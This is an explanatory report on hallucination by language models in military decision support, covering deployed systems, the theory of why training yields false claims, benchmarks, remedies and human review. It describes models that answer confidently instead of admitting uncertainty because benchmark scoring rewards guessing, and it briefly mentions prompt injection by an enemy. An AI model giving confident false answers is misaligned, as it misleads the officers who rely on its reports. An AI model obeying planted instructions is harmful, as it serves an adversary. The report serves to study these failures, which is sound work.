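# Hallucination in AI Systems Used for Military Decision Support, and Whether Human-Machine Teaming Can Contain It

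## What hallucination means and where military staffs meet it

Armed forces have long used software to support decisions, and they now use large language models (LLMs) too. An LLM is an AI system trained on a large amount of text that generates its answer piece by piece, with each piece a likely continuation of what came before. It may be part of a decision-support system, which is software that informs or recommends a military decision that a human formally makes. LLMs sometimes produce false statements that read as fluently as true ones, which researchers call hallucination. The usual safeguard is a person who works with the machine and checks its output. How well this works depends partly on the type of error.

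Suppose an intelligence analyst gives a model five reports about a river crossing and asks for a summary. One report lists twelve thirty-tonne trucks on the east bank. Another gives the bridge's load limit as twenty tonnes. The other three describe fuel deliveries, a closed road and engine noise at night. The summary covers all five accurately, but it also says that an air-defence battery arrived on Tuesday, although none of the reports mentions a battery.

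The model added the battery to what was in its sources. It could also have contradicted them, for instance by giving the bridge a limit of forty tonnes. Or the analyst might have asked how far the battery's missiles reach, without supplying any document, and received a wrong figure. That answer would be false about the world, but there would be no source to compare it with. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, calls output intrinsic hallucination if it contradicts the supplied text, and extrinsic hallucination if it conflicts with the training data or with reality. Cossio also distinguishes faithfulness, which is adherence to the input, from factuality, which is correctness.

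A sentence can meet one of these standards and fail the other. The sixth sentence is true if there really is an air-defence battery at the crossing, even though the reports don't support it, and a faithful summary can be false because one of the five reports is wrong. In the strict sense, a hallucination is an output presented as fact that is both false and unsupported by the system's sources. An analyst can usually check only whether the sources support a sentence, because the analyst is still trying to find out whether the battery exists. In practice, it makes sense to treat an unsupported sentence as a hallucination until someone finds support for it.

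That rule needs an exception for sound inferences. If the summary had concluded that the trucks are too heavy for the bridge, the conclusion would be sound even though no single report stated it. In MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, Garrett Lee of the software company Broadcom gave the example of a system that combines maintenance, supply and deployment records into an assessment of which units will struggle over the next 60 days. Lee worried that such an assessment could be more sensitive than the records behind it. It would also take longer to check for accuracy, because a reviewer has to find the premises and decide whether the conclusion follows, rather than look for a matching sentence.

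### Four other failures

People often call any mistake involving AI a "hallucination." This use of the word covers at least four other kinds of failure, and a checker has to look in a different place for each one.

| Failure | At the river crossing | Where a checker has to look |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A battery that appears in no report | The source documents, sentence by sentence |
| Misclassification by a vision system | Software labels a crane as a missile launcher | The image itself, and a second image from another angle or sensor |
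| Correct summary of outdated data | The truck count is accurate and a month old | The date of each record, and anything newer |
| Poor plan built on true facts | The plan allows one hour for a four-hour crossing | The assumptions, timings and arithmetic of the plan |
| Data corrupted by an enemy | The trucks are inflatable decoys | How the information reached the staff, and a source outside the enemy's control |

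Comparing the summary with its sources finds the invented battery. It finds none of the other four problems.

A vision system errs by mislabeling something that is really in the picture. Such errors are more likely when the scene differs from the training images. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of software that identifies flooded buildings from the air, where a model trained on Houston would not necessarily perform well on Russia or Germany. The person checking the label therefore ought to know where the training images came from as well as what the picture shows, but an operator in the field may have no way to learn the source of those images.

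Stale or overlooked data can do as much damage as invented data. The 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, seems closer to a case of overlooked data than to hallucination, since The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes it to a missed note that identified the school.

Probasco and colleagues use an old example from Herodotus to show how true information can lead to a bad decision. King Croesus asked an oracle whether to attack Persia and was told that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked and destroyed his own. Fact-checking would not have helped him; he needed someone to question what he had concluded from the answer.

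Enemy action is the hardest of the four to find from inside a headquarters, because the documents, the dates and the reasoning may all be in order. An enemy can also target the model directly. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025) lists among the risks prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text that the model will later process. A checker would then have to read the raw input, including any part a person would normally skip.

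### The systems in use in 2026

The best-known US system is the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, which grew out of a 2017 programme to label objects in drone footage. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* describes a platform that takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals. Vision software draws yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another function proposes a munition and an aircraft or other weapons platform for each target. Maven has also used Claude, an LLM from Anthropic, according to a Reuters story in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). An "AI error" in Maven could therefore be a wrong label or an invented sentence, so readers need to check which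 is meant.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). The growth came with Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran, in which Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days.

Far more people use GenAI.mil, a portal the Pentagon opened in December 2025 that now gives staff access to the commercial models Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. About 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel have used it, and roughly half a million do so nearly every day, according to an official quoted in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026), published a day later, gives a higher figure, so the exact number is uncertain. Much of this use is clerical,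 such as the memos, slides and award packages mentioned in BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. But the Pentagon plans to put the same kind of model on its secret and top-secret networks, where a summary is more likely to be used in an operation.

US defence policy favours adopting AI quickly. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, set out to become an "AI-first" force. One of its seven lead projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Under the memorandum, new models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and leaders are to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Replacing models this quickly probably makes their output harder to check, because a staff that has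 learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to learn it again for the next.

Other armed forces are acquiring or seeking similar systems. NATO acquired a version of Maven in 2025. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) reviews thousands of procurement requests that China's military published in 2023 and 2024, and finds that the military was seeking AI for command, intelligence and targeting.

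### Where AI output enters a decision

A false claim can enter at several points between the first report and the final order. Its possible effects and how soon anyone would notice it vary a good deal depending on where it enters.

Summarising intelligence is the task closest to what LLMs do well. Johansson and Riihonen had Microsoft's Copilot summarise a handbook and a mission report and were satisfied with the results, although its suggestions for what to summarise changed from one day to another for no apparent reason. MeriTalk describes an agent that cut the time needed to write a short incident report from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. A false sentence in a summary can do harm when later work treats it as fact. If someone copies the false claim about the air-defence battery into a second report without saying that a chatbot produced it, the next reader sees two reports that agree.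 Recording each claim's provenance, meaning where it came from and whether a machine produced it, protects against this. Without that record, the error may stay in the files indefinitely or surface very late. In 2026, US aircraft were already aloft for the boarding of a Chinese ship when officials traced the claim about its cargo to a chatbot, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

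At target nomination, a staff proposes an object, a building or a person for attack. An AI system might falsely state that a house serves as a command post. If nobody catches the error, the attack may hit civilians, friendly troops or nothing of value. The error may come to light within hours of the strike if a drone can see the wreckage of the wrong vehicle, or never if the building has collapsed and nobody counts who was inside. On CBS News, the analyst Aaron McLean described algorithms that not only build targeting packages and assign the aircraft or missiles but also assess the damage. If the same data feeds all these steps, the damage assessment is a weak check on the nomination.

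Weapon matching, the choice of a munition and something to deliver it, is probably the easiest step to protect from hallucination. It relies on facts such as range, blast radius and how many missiles a unit has left. Armed forces keep tables of these, so a person or an ordinary program can check every figure against them before launch. If nobody does, a wrong range leads to a miss, and a wrong blast radius may lead to the deaths of people near a correctly identified target.

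A course of action is a proposed plan that a staff puts before a commander, often one of several. If every plan wrongly assumes that a bridge can carry forty tonnes, the staff will discover the error when the first tank reaches the river, which could be days after the decision. If a false fact leads the commander to reject a good plan, the staff may never discover the error, because nobody carries out the plan. Forecasts are even harder to check. Probasco and colleagues compare them with a fair coin: many flips establish that heads has a probability of one half, but the result of the next flip remains uncertain. If a system gives a plan a 70 per cent chance of success and the plan fails, that one failure cannot show that the figure was wrong.

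Hallucination can also affect advice to political and military leaders in a crisis, including early warning that another country is preparing for war. A false claim can then prompt actions that make it appear true. For example, if a system falsely reports that a neighbour has begun to fuel its missiles, the government may put its own forces on alert. The neighbour may notice and start fuelling, so that the next satellite image appears to confirm the report. The result could be a war that neither side intended, and the leaders might not learn that the first report was false until the other side's archives opened decades later.

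### Why checking is harder than in an office

An office worker who doubts a chatbot's claim about a regulation can look the regulation up. Grounding, the standard technical aid, supports this kind of check by making a model answer from supplied documents or data, which the reader can open, instead of from what it absorbed in training. A second aid is abstention, in which the model gives no answer when its confidence is low. This spares the reader a false claim but leaves someone else to find the answer.

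Secrecy weakens grounding because the person who reviews a summary may lack the clearance to open the report behind it, and a public search will not establish where an enemy brigade is. GenAI.mil launched with Gemini grounded in stored Google search results. BGR reports that some service members saw this as a problem in its own right, since poor search results could contaminate the answers.

Staffs also often have no settled truth to check against. Weather forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but wars are rarer and the enemy's intentions stay hidden. Probasco and colleagues cite research finding that few tactical or operational models, other than physics-based ones, have been adequately validated. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points to the scarcity of combat data and to deception as a source of bias in the data that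 exists. Deception also makes checking a second source less reliable, since two reports may agree because the enemy staged both.

Public figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a checker has for each recommendation. Tom's Hardware reports a claim by the director of the US agency for satellite intelligence that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. It also reports a separate claim that a corps headquarters needed only about 20 people for output that had taken 2,000 in the Iraq war. If 20 people shared 1,000 recommendations an hour equally, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention. This is a limiting case, because the Iran campaign had a much lower hourly rate and many more than 20 people at work. Its 13,000 targets over 38 days average about 14 an hour, and the reported 1,000 in the first 24 hours average about 42. Checkers therefore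 had more time per target on average than the claimed capacity suggests, though these averages don't show the rush after a new sighting.

A military staff differs from an office mainly because some of its acts are final. A strike can't be withdrawn the next morning like a wrong memo, so only the checks that come before it can prevent the harm.

### Teaming, approval and two kinds of misjudgement

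Human-machine teaming means dividing a task between people and AI so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. According to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a person may supervise an AI aide or collaborate with it as an equal, and an AI system may limit what the person does. AI can also check people's work. Probasco and colleagues describe REASON, a US research programme for software that challenges intelligence analysts' conclusions.

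Some researchers dislike the word "team". Ben Shneiderman, quoted by the National Academies committee, argues that it misleads users about what the software can do, and prefers terms such as "supertool". The committee kept the metaphor, partly because armed forces already work with animals such as dogs without mistaking them for human colleagues. But it acknowledged that current AI falls well short of an effective teammate, and said that a team will outperform people or AI alone only if the humans can understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions based on its output, and control it in time.

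Human in the loop is a minimal form of teaming in which a person must approve what the machine proposes before anything happens. Palantir publicly describes Maven this way, saying that humans remain responsible for selecting and approving targets. A NATO working group, also cited by the National Academies, set five conditions for meaningful human control: freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to intervene, sufficient understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict the system's behaviour. An approval button provides a choice and a way to stop the system, but it does not provide time or understanding, so an officer can approve a list without reading it and still be in the loop. In a fuller division of labour, the analyst of the river reports might note the main points before seeing the summary, and the software might link each sentence to its source.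 The analyst could then spend most of the available time on the sentence about the battery, which has no link.

A person checking a machine's output can trust it too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. An officer who approves a false claim that no available evidence contradicts has made a mistake, but has not shown automation bias. Owen Daniels of CSET warned in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) against defaulting to a machine's judgement. LLMs may make this more tempting because, as CSET notes, they can present wrong information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's output even when it is right, which could lead a military staff to ignore a true warning.

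Measuring a checker takes at least two numbers. Suppose a summary has 100 sentences, 10 of them false, and a reviewer strikes out 7 of the false ones and 9 of the 90 true ones. The detection rate, the share of false outputs that the checker catches, is 70 per cent. The false alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the checker wrongly rejects, is 10 per cent. The three false sentences that reach the commander are the residual error. A reviewer who struck out all 100 sentences would bring the residual error to zero, but the false alarm rate would be 100 per cent.

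## Theory and tests of models: why they hallucinate and how often

The reviewer in that example faced 10 false sentences in 100. The number a real reviewer faces depends on the model, the task and any screening the software does of its own output.

### Why training produces false statements

Developers train an LLM in two stages. In pretraining, they fit it to a huge body of text so that it gives high probability to similar text. In post-training, they adjust it towards the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) identifies a cause of hallucination in each stage. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. A later article in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), restates the argument and adds an experiment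 on four commercial models.

Falsehoods in the training text cause some errors, but models would still make errors if every training document were accurate. A model learns spelling almost perfectly because the same patterns recur in millions of sentences, but there is no pattern from which it can work out a person's birthday. If the text never gives that birthday, the model has still learned that a date follows the words "was born on", so it produces one. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

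Their proof compares writing with judging. Take all the plausible texts on a subject and divide them into valid ones and errors. Then set a test in which half the items are valid texts from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. The model serves as judge: a text counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues show that

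error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

Here δ measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's own output and the share of the training text that lie above that probability threshold. Pretraining tends to make δ small. The middle term is also small for a fact like a birthday, which has 364 wrong answers for each right one. So if the model misjudges 10 per cent of the items, about 20 per cent or more of what it writes on the subject will be wrong.

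A simpler estimate applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. The hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of these facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. LLMs rarely get national capitals wrong, because every capital appears many times. The estimate is based on Alan Turing's method of estimating what a sample has missed. Suppose an observer logs 100 vehicles on a road, and 20 of them are of a type that occurs only once in the log. The chance that the next vehicle will be of a type not yet in the log is then about 20 per cent. According to Kalai and colleagues, follow-up experiments by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely support the predicted link between facts that appear once and hallucination.

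Much of what a military staff wants to know appears in few texts. The range of a widely exported missile appears in many public texts, but a battery's position on a particular day may appear in only one report.

Models can also get facts wrong that appear often in their training data. Academic references usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. Models miscount letters for a related reason, since they process text in chunks larger than a letter. A model could therefore misstate a weapon's range even when that range is well documented.

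These results depend on what counts as a fact. Kalai and Vempala (2024), whose theory this work extends, count a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents from which the training text comes, whether or not it is true. *Innovation* (2026) explains that a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates in this sense if and only if it produces statements absent from Wikipedia. A correct new deduction would therefore count as a hallucination, but repeating one of Wikipedia's mistakes would not. The 2025 and 2026 papers avoid this by defining an error as any falsehood, but they have to assume that the training text contains none.

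Some researchers claim that no model can ever be free of hallucination. Cossio summarises a proof by Xu and colleagues (2024), which lists all possible models and constructs a set of right answers that differs from the first model's output on one question, from the second model's output on another, and so on, so that every model is wrong somewhere. Because these answers are constructed for the proof, it doesn't show how often a model will be wrong in practice. It also allows only one correct output per question, so "I don't know" normally counts as an error. Kalai and colleagues note that a model which always answers "I don't know" makes no errors. The two positions are compatible because a model can avoid false statements by leaving questions unanswered, even though it can't answer every question correctly.

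Post-training removes many errors, including common misconceptions picked up from training text, but it can also add a bias. Human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), and training on their ratings teaches the model to favor confident, fluent answers too. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters prefer answers that agree with them. An officer who asks whether the latest reports confirm an expected attack may therefore get a "yes" that the reports don't support.

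### What a wrong answer costs

Developers compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten influential benchmarks and found that only WildBench gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench's scoring guide suggests 3 or 4 points out of 10 for an answer that doesn't help the user, and 5 or 6 for a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

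Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The o4-mini model got 20.6 per cent right and 76.8 per cent wrong, and left 2.6 per cent unanswered. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and 20.8 per cent wrong, and left 63.2 per cent unanswered. The o4-mini model was more accurate, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

A penalty for errors changes the ranking. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × L points on average. This is more than zero only if p exceeds the threshold t = L/(1 + L). A tester who wants answers only when p exceeds t should therefore set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t).

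If errors carry no penalty, t is zero and any guess with some chance of success is worth making. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. A guess with a 60 per cent chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so abstaining is better. With an 80 per cent chance, the average score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so answering is better. For t = 0.9, the penalty rises to 9.

The right threshold depends on the consequences of a mistake. Kalai and colleagues remark that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than hallucinating an elevator's capacity, and a bridge's load limit seems similar to the elevator's capacity. Early warning is harder because the formula does not penalise silence. If a missed warning loses 1 point and a false one loses 3, answering has the higher expected score whenever p − (1 − p) × 3 is greater than −1, which lowers the threshold from 75 to 50 per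 cent. A headquarters could reasonably want a more cautious model for target nomination than for warning.

Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. In February 2026 they tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, worse than the zero they would have received for answering nothing.

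### Machine-side remedies

Grounding software cuts the supplied documents into passages, finds those closest in meaning to the question, and puts them into the model's input with an instruction to answer from them. This helps a great deal with rare facts, because the model doesn't need to have learned them in training. Grounding fails when the search misses the right passage or the model adds something the passage doesn't contain.

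The second failure is common. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, a benchmark with 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60 per cent of cases without web search and about 30 per cent with it. On the research questions, searching cut the rate of faulty references from 38.6 to 7 per cent. Claims that the cited source didn't support fell by a smaller proportion, from 83.9 to 29.5 per cent. Newer models may well do better on these questions, which are hard by design. But an analyst who trusts every sentence with a working link will miss unsupported claims, because the link shows only that the document exists.

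Abstention requires some signal of when the model is unsure. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* cites evidence that larger models are reasonably calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that their stated confidence roughly matches how often they are right. But according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, calibration is particularly poor on rare topics and on inputs unlike the training data, which is where a military user would most need it. Abstention also suppresses some answers that would have been right.

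Comparing a model's answers to a repeated question can measure its uncertainty from outside the model. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* explains that when a model lacks the knowledge to answer, its answers tend to be arbitrary and to change from one attempt to the next. To calculate what is called semantic entropy, software asks the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. If ten answers about a missile's range all amount to 40 kilometres, the entropy is zero. If five give 40, three give 70 and two give 120, it is about 1.5 bits, and the software can warn the user or withhold the answer.

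Kalai and colleagues tested a simple version on the SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, the software replaced them with "I don't know". The table shows the results as percentages of all questions. The figures for wrong answers are the published accuracy minus the published score with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
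|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and one third for Claude, but it also removed some right answers for every model. The remaining wrong answers are a problem for a human reviewer because they are mostly errors that the model repeats. A model that has learned a wrong range from a popular website will give the same wrong range ten times out of ten, so its semantic entropy will be zero.

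A second model can check the first. Suppose the first model makes 10 false claims in 100 and the checker catches 80 per cent of false claims. If the checker is equally likely to catch each of the 10, two will remain. Similar models probably don't meet that condition. If both were trained on much the same public text, they share many gaps and misconceptions, so the checker will often rate the first model's false claims as plausible. In the worst case, all 10 get through. Kalai and colleagues note that model graders sometimes accept long, wrong answers even to mathematical problems, where answers are easiest to verify. A model from another company may help somewhat, but it seems better to give the checker evidence that the first model didn't have, such as a weapons table or the original report.

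### Rates on current benchmarks

A "hallucination rate" means little unless the reader knows what the benchmark counts. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model did not get right that it answered wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Around 1 November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent and Command A+ at 14 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. The benchmark's net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

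A person reading an answer wants to know how likely it is to be false, which can be calculated approximately from the published figures. The figures in the last column are a year older and come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Gemini 4 Carbon, 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1, 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 59 | 68 | 53 |
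| Wrong | 5 | 22 | 41 |
| Partial answer or none | 37 | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 7% | 24% | 44% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 | 45 | 2 | −71 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gets about nine more questions right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong. Which model is preferable depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right answer earns one, Gemini 4 Carbon is clearly preferable.

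Hallucination rates have fallen sharply. When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, and Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. The current version has dropped questions that had become too easy, so the real improvement is probably larger than the table shows. Most of the gain between the two Gemini models came from abstaining, since the number of right answers rose only a little while the number of wrong ones fell by almost nine tenths.

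A low rate can also be misleading. The lowest hallucination rate Artificial Analysis recorded on the benchmark's previous version was 1 per cent, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. It must have declined nearly every question it couldn't answer, and a model of that size probably can't answer many.

Models hallucinate much less when they summarise a text they are given than when they answer from memory. The software company Vectara gives models short documents and counts the share of summaries containing information that isn't in the original. TechRepublic's *AI Models Least & Most Likely to Invent Information* reported that rates in August 2025 ran from 0.8 per cent for o3-mini to 4.9 per cent for GPT-5 mini. These models are old by now, but the comparison still matters because writing an intelligence summary is closer to Vectara's task than to recall. However, an intelligence summary is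 longer and draws on more documents, so there are more places for an error.

Some testers have started to change the incentives that Kalai and colleagues criticise. Besides the net score, Artificial Analysis runs a version of a legal benchmark with 120 tasks. In this version, work containing a material hallucination receives no credit, even if it meets every other criterion. If developers compete on such scores, models will probably abstain more often.

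### Tests on military material

The US Air Force reported seeing no hallucinations in one trial with its own staff, but published tests of the software alone on military material are few and small. *HemingwAI* (Adams and Banerjee, 2026), a paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium, describes a checking system from the defence contractor ASRC Federal. Adams, Banerjee and their co-authors work or intern at ASRC Federal, so the company was testing its own product.

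HemingwAI works alongside any LLM. It breaks an answer into separate claims, searches reference documents for passages relevant to each claim, and labels each claim supported, contradicted or unverifiable. A small language model then rates the answer for relevance, completeness and subjectivity. The user sees the text with coloured highlights and links to the source page for each claim.

The developers first tested HemingwAI on HaluBench, a public set of about 15,000 questions and answers. Each comes with a reference passage and a label showing whether the answer contains a hallucination. They used random runs of 100 items and compared HemingwAI with Llama 3.2 working alone as a detector. HemingwAI was 11 to 21 per cent better at telling true answers from false ones. The comparison somewhat favours HemingwAI, because Llama 3.2 was already an old, small model by 2026. HemingwAI could also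 search the reference passages, and the paper doesn't mention giving them to Llama 3.2, so part of the gain may come from having the documents.

The company's own military experts then tried the system on openly available US Army manuals. One asked how the March 2025 edition of the Army's operations manual compares with the October 2022 edition on intelligence preparation. HemingwAI found support for every claim in the answer, and the experts agreed. In a live demonstration, the underlying model expanded the abbreviation PIR as "Productive Intelligence Requirement". HemingwAI marked this as a contradiction and linked to the paragraph with the correct term, "Priority Intelligence Requirements".

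Catching an error like that could matter to a staff. But Adams and Banerjee report only "strong alignment" with the experts' judgement. They don't say how many questions the experts asked, how many false claims the system missed or how many true ones it flagged, so the pilot gives no detection rate or false alarm rate. The confidence score is the share of claims with support in the documents, not the probability that the answer is true. In one example, the system verified 18 of 22 claims and displayed 81.8 per cent.

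In the other study, from Brazil, Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built a grounded system for air force analysts who work offline and ran it on a laptop with three small open models. They tested it with ten multiple-choice questions, in Portuguese, on the basics of an air force manual for identifying radars and other electronic targets. Four image analysts took the same test with the manual at hand, in an average of 26.5 minutes. Three of them got all ten questions right and the fourth got eight. With Qwen 2.5, the system got eight right in 7.1 minutes.

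The abstract describes this as matching the human score, but it matches only the weakest analyst's. With ten questions, a score of eight is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 49 and 94 per cent. The fast result came from asking only for the letter of the answer. When the researchers also required a short justification, which a human checker would need, Qwen 2.5 took 20.3 minutes to reach the same score, and the smallest model, Llama 3.1, fell from seven correct answers to five. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the written justification leads the model to a wrong final choice, although they also used a more random setting for those runs.

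The study didn't measure hallucination directly. A wrong letter could come from a failed search, a misreading or an invention, and the system could not abstain under the test format. Nobody worked with the system in this pilot, but the researchers plan to have the same analysts write target reports with its help. They also plan to add automatic checks of whether its answers stick to the manual.

### Secret data, jargon, conflicting reports and deception

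Neither test used classified material, and public benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests that do. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models the scores on public and private questions were nearly identical, which is good evidence that models haven't just memorised the published questions. But the private questions cover the same civilian subjects. A commercial model has presumably never seen a classified report on a brigade's position, so its answer depends entirely on the search and the report. To learn the error rate, an armed force would have to test the model on the force's own network with its own documents, and outsiders would probably never see the result.

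Military jargon makes the problem worse. When Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots what PGGB stands for, each invented a different answer (one correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain). HemingwAI could correct the expansion of PIR because an Army manual defines it. No manual will contain an abbreviation that a unit coined last month, so a checker can at best mark its expansion as unverifiable.

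Most benchmark questions have a single right answer, but a military staff may have one report of twelve trucks and another of twenty. A model that picks either number can cite a source, and a checker that retrieves only the matching report would mark the claim as supported. A good summary would give both numbers and say which report is more recent or closer to the scene, but tests like SimpleQA and HaluBench don't reward that answer.

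Deception can defeat all the remedies at once. If the twelve trucks are inflatable decoys, a grounded model will faithfully repeat the false report. If it is asked ten times, its answers will agree, so there will be no sign of uncertainty to trigger an abstention. A second model with the same documents will confirm the number, and HemingwAI would highlight it in green. A model could score perfectly on every benchmark described here and still report the decoys as trucks.

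## Theory of checking: how many false claims a human reviewer can catch

Some false claims survive grounding, abstention and machine cross-checks, and a human reviewer then has to find them. The simplest model of the result is

residual error = number of claims × hallucination rate × (1 − detection rate)

As an illustration, suppose an AI system gives a staff 1,000 claims, 2 per cent of which are false. The reviewer catches 70 per cent of the false claims and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the true ones. The reviewer therefore catches 14 of the 20 false claims and misses 6, but also rejects 49 of the 980 true claims, so only 14 of the 63 rejections (22 per cent) are correct.

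A detection rate of 70 per cent may be too high. Physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). At a detection rate of 30 per cent, the reviewer would miss 14 of the 20 false claims.

If a better model cuts the hallucination rate to 0.2 per cent, only 2 of 1,000 claims are false, and the reviewer catches 1.4 of them on average. But the reviewer still rejects about 50 true claims, so fewer than 3 per cent of the rejections are correct. The reviewer will probably learn that objecting is usually a mistake.

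The same arithmetic applies to software checkers. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that look for false citations, concludes that checking with an LLM is worthwhile only in a narrow range of cases, where either false citations are common or a person sorts out the false alarms afterwards.

### Why reviewers miss more when errors are rare

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study yes-or-no judgements, helps explain how well a reviewer can tell false claims from true ones. In this theory, each claim arouses some amount of suspicion. False claims arouse more on average, but some true claims look odd and some false ones look fine, so the two groups overlap. Sensitivity is how far apart the groups are, which depends on the reviewer's knowledge and evidence. The criterion is the amount of suspicion at which the reviewer objects. A reviewer who raises the criterion objects to fewer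 true claims but also catches fewer false ones.

The best criterion for rejecting a claim depends on how common false claims are. There are 49 true claims for each false one at a hallucination rate of 2 per cent, and 499 at 0.2 per cent, so an objection needs about ten times as much evidence at the lower rate. The theory usually assumes that a reviewer's suspicion follows two bell curves of equal width, one for true claims and one for false claims. On that assumption, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of false claims and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones is using the best criterion for the 2 per cent rate if they consider missing a false claim about 15 times as bad as rejecting a true one. If the reviewer adjusts perfectly to the 0.2 per cent rate, they catch only 29 per cent of false claims.

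| Per 1,000 claims (illustrative) | 2% false | 0.2% false, same criterion | 0.2% false, adjusted criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims caught | 14 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| False claims let through | 6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| True claims wrongly rejected | 49 | 50 | 3 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 22% | 3% | 15% |

The reviewer in the last column is as able and conscientious as before. The staff are still better off with the better model, because 1.4 false claims get through instead of 6. But most of the improvement comes from the model, since only 2 of its false claims would get through if nobody checked.

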